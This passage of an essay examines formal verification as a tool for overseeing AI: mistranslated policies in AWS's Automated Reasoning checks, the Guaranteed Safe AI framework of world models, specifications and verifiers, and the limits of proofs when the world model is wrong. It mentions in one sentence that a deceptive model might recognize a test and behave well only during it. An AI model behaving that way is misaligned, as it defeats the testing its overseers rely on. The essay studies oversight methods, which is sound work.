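(by_email ∧ hours ≤ 24) → accepted.

This version guarantees that the airline accepts timely emails but doesn't limit what else it accepts. The chatbot's answer no longer contradicts it, so the check finds no conflict. The two formulas use the same variables and would look alike to a busy reviewer.

The service depends on two translations. The first, from the document to the policy, happens once, and a person can review it. The second turns each question and answer into values for the variables, and nobody can review that for every customer. For example, if a customer writes "I booked on Monday", the service has to work out the value of `hours`.

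AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A later post, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, explains that the figure applies to unambiguous translations into logic, which excludes many of the cases where one would expect mistakes. The 99% is also a maximum, and a rate for recognizing correct answers doesn't show how many wrong ones get through. No one seems to have independently measured the service's errors, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the service works on a real policy.

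AWS acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer defines the policy. In June 2026 it added tools for improving policies, described in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). Customers can write test cases in ordinary language, much like the probes used to test theorem statements. The system identifies why a test fails and proposes a change to the logic, which a person must approve. In the airline example, a test about a late email would reveal the reversed arrow.

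Policies are fairly easy to formalize because companies write them as rules. But words such as "reasonable" and "promptly" have no exact translation, so a customer has to replace them with numbers or leave those parts of the policy to human judgement.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal would apply formal proof to an AI system's effects on the world. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this approach and lists Christian Szegedy's 2020 proposal for autoformalization as a central example. Szegedy is one of the paper's seventeen authors.

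They start from the limits of testing. People who try to provoke failures in a model may miss serious ones, and a deceptive model might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Tests also say little about situations unlike those the testers tried. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to meet standards closer to those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, with a numerical guarantee of safety. Producing one takes three components:

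- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability. In simplified notation, the verifier might prove that

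Pr_M(the system violates S) ≤ ε for every M in 𝓜,

where S is the safety specification, ε is a small number, and 𝓜 is a set of world models. Using a set makes it possible to handle situations in which nobody knows the right probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally decide through collective deliberation how much risk to allow.

Anthropic's proofs about the 123 libraries have the same structure on a small scale. The world model describes a processor and an operating system, the specification forbids crashes, and Rocq's kernel checks the proof. The approach works well for these proofs because people designed the processor to follow written rules. Someone modeling a hospital or a power grid has no such rules to start from and also has to model people.

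The safety specification is also much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that never takes an action that could plausibly harm a human. This requires formal definitions of "harm" and of what it means to cause it, and they say that neither is easy to formalize in general, though theoretical proposals exist. The concepts in a safety rule have no library comparable to Mathlib, where a mathematician can find "prime" already defined. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or definitions of harm that apply only in a particular setting.

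Since 2024, work on proofs has advanced faster than almost anyone expected, as the formalizations of 2026 show, but world models are further behind. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models of their surroundings that are accurate and open to formal analysis, and should detect when reality departs from them. It cites early results in which researchers measured how inaccurate a learned model's simplified picture was, but it presents its overall proposal as a vision for future research. Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (October 2026) reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions don't show that a world model is safe. An error in what the system observes or remembers can spread into its plans and actions, and later updates can preserve it.

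### When the model of the world is wrong

Critics object that a proof about a model of the world is only as good as the model. For example, a warehouse robot might move at a speed *v* of 2 metres per second and brake as soon as its sensors detect a person. With a deceleration of *a* metres per second squared, it needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. On the usual floor *a* is 4, so the robot stops within half a metre, and a verifier could prove that it never hits anyone who stands at least that far away when it detects them. If someone spills oil and *a* falls to 1, the robot needs 2 metres and may hit somebody, even though the proof contains no mistake.

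Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this by requiring the world model to cover all the future effects that matter for the safety specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. The robot's designers might allow a to be anything from 1 to 4, rather than exactly 4, and prove that the robot is safe at a distance of 2 metres. The guarantee then holds even if the model is inaccurate, as long as reality stays within the model's limits.

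This reply works well when people know what can vary and roughly by how much. But if the model allows for a frictionless floor, nobody can prove that a moving robot will stop, so the proof can cover only a robot that doesn't move. Overestimating the variation also doesn't help with something that nobody thought to include, such as a person behind a shelf whom the sensors can't detect.

Suppose the proof establishes that the probability of harm is at most ε if the model is right, and that the model has a probability δ of being wrong in a way that matters. The overall probability of harm is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the bound is about one in a hundred, and almost all of it comes from possible errors in the model. A better proof can reduce ε but not δ, and no prover can calculate δ.

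Defenders can fairly answer that testing has the same weakness. An engineer who drives a car safely for a million miles also has to assume that future roads will resemble past ones. A formal model at least makes such assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly notes that a proof about software depends on a property, a model, assumptions and a match between the model and the deployed system, and treats these as conditions that make the evidence meaningful.

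The defenders seem right about systems with narrow tasks and well-understood surroundings, and the critics about general-purpose AI systems. A system that advises governments or runs companies can affect the world in too many ways for anyone to list, and much of the danger comes from effects that nobody foresaw. If an AI system has to write the world model because people can't, people would still have to check a description of the world that may be far longer than any set of mathematical definitions.

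### Which kinds of reasoning have a formal target?

The following table sorts the kinds of reasoning that an overseer is likely to meet in a model's work.

| Kind of reasoning | Is there a formal target? | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Yes, usually with existing definitions | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Code | Yes, but someone often has to write the specification | Whether the specification covers what users need |
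| Experiment | For the calculations and statistics | Whether the data are sound and the assumptions hold |
| Plan | Only relative to a model of the situation | Whether the model is accurate enough |
| Value judgement | Only after people have agreed on a rule | Whether the rule is right |

Only part of an experimental argument can be checked this way, because such arguments mix deduction with other kinds of inference. Blanchet's system formalized a paper on how to estimate the effect of a treatment. Lean could check whether the paper's formulas follow from assumptions such as random assignment, but not whether a clinic really assigned its patients at random. Researchers also argue from results to their most likely explanation, for example that a training run failed because of a faulty data set. Even the best available explanation may not follow from the evidence, in which case a faithful translation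 would have no proof.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between kinds of reasoning in a safety case, which is an organized argument that a system is safe enough to use. Formal verification mainly supports deductive reasoning, while expert assessments, scenarios and forecasts support reasoning by analogy or from evidence to explanation. Most safety cases for AI systems will probably need both, and proving one part doesn't make an expert's estimate in another part any more reliable.

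Proof is more useful for some plans than for others. An agent's plan for moving a company's records to a new database runs in software that people designed, so one can specify that no record may disappear and try to prove that the plan ensures this. A plan for negotiating with a supplier depends on how the supplier will react. One could model the supplier and prove that the plan succeeds in the model, but the proof would add very little because nearly all the uncertainty is about the supplier.

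Formalizing a value judgement can hide the decision that matters most. Suppose a model generates an argument that a drug's benefits justify its side effects. This can be expressed as an inequality between two totals, which a computer can easily check. But someone first had to decide how many headaches are as bad as one stroke, and that number enters the proof as an assumption.
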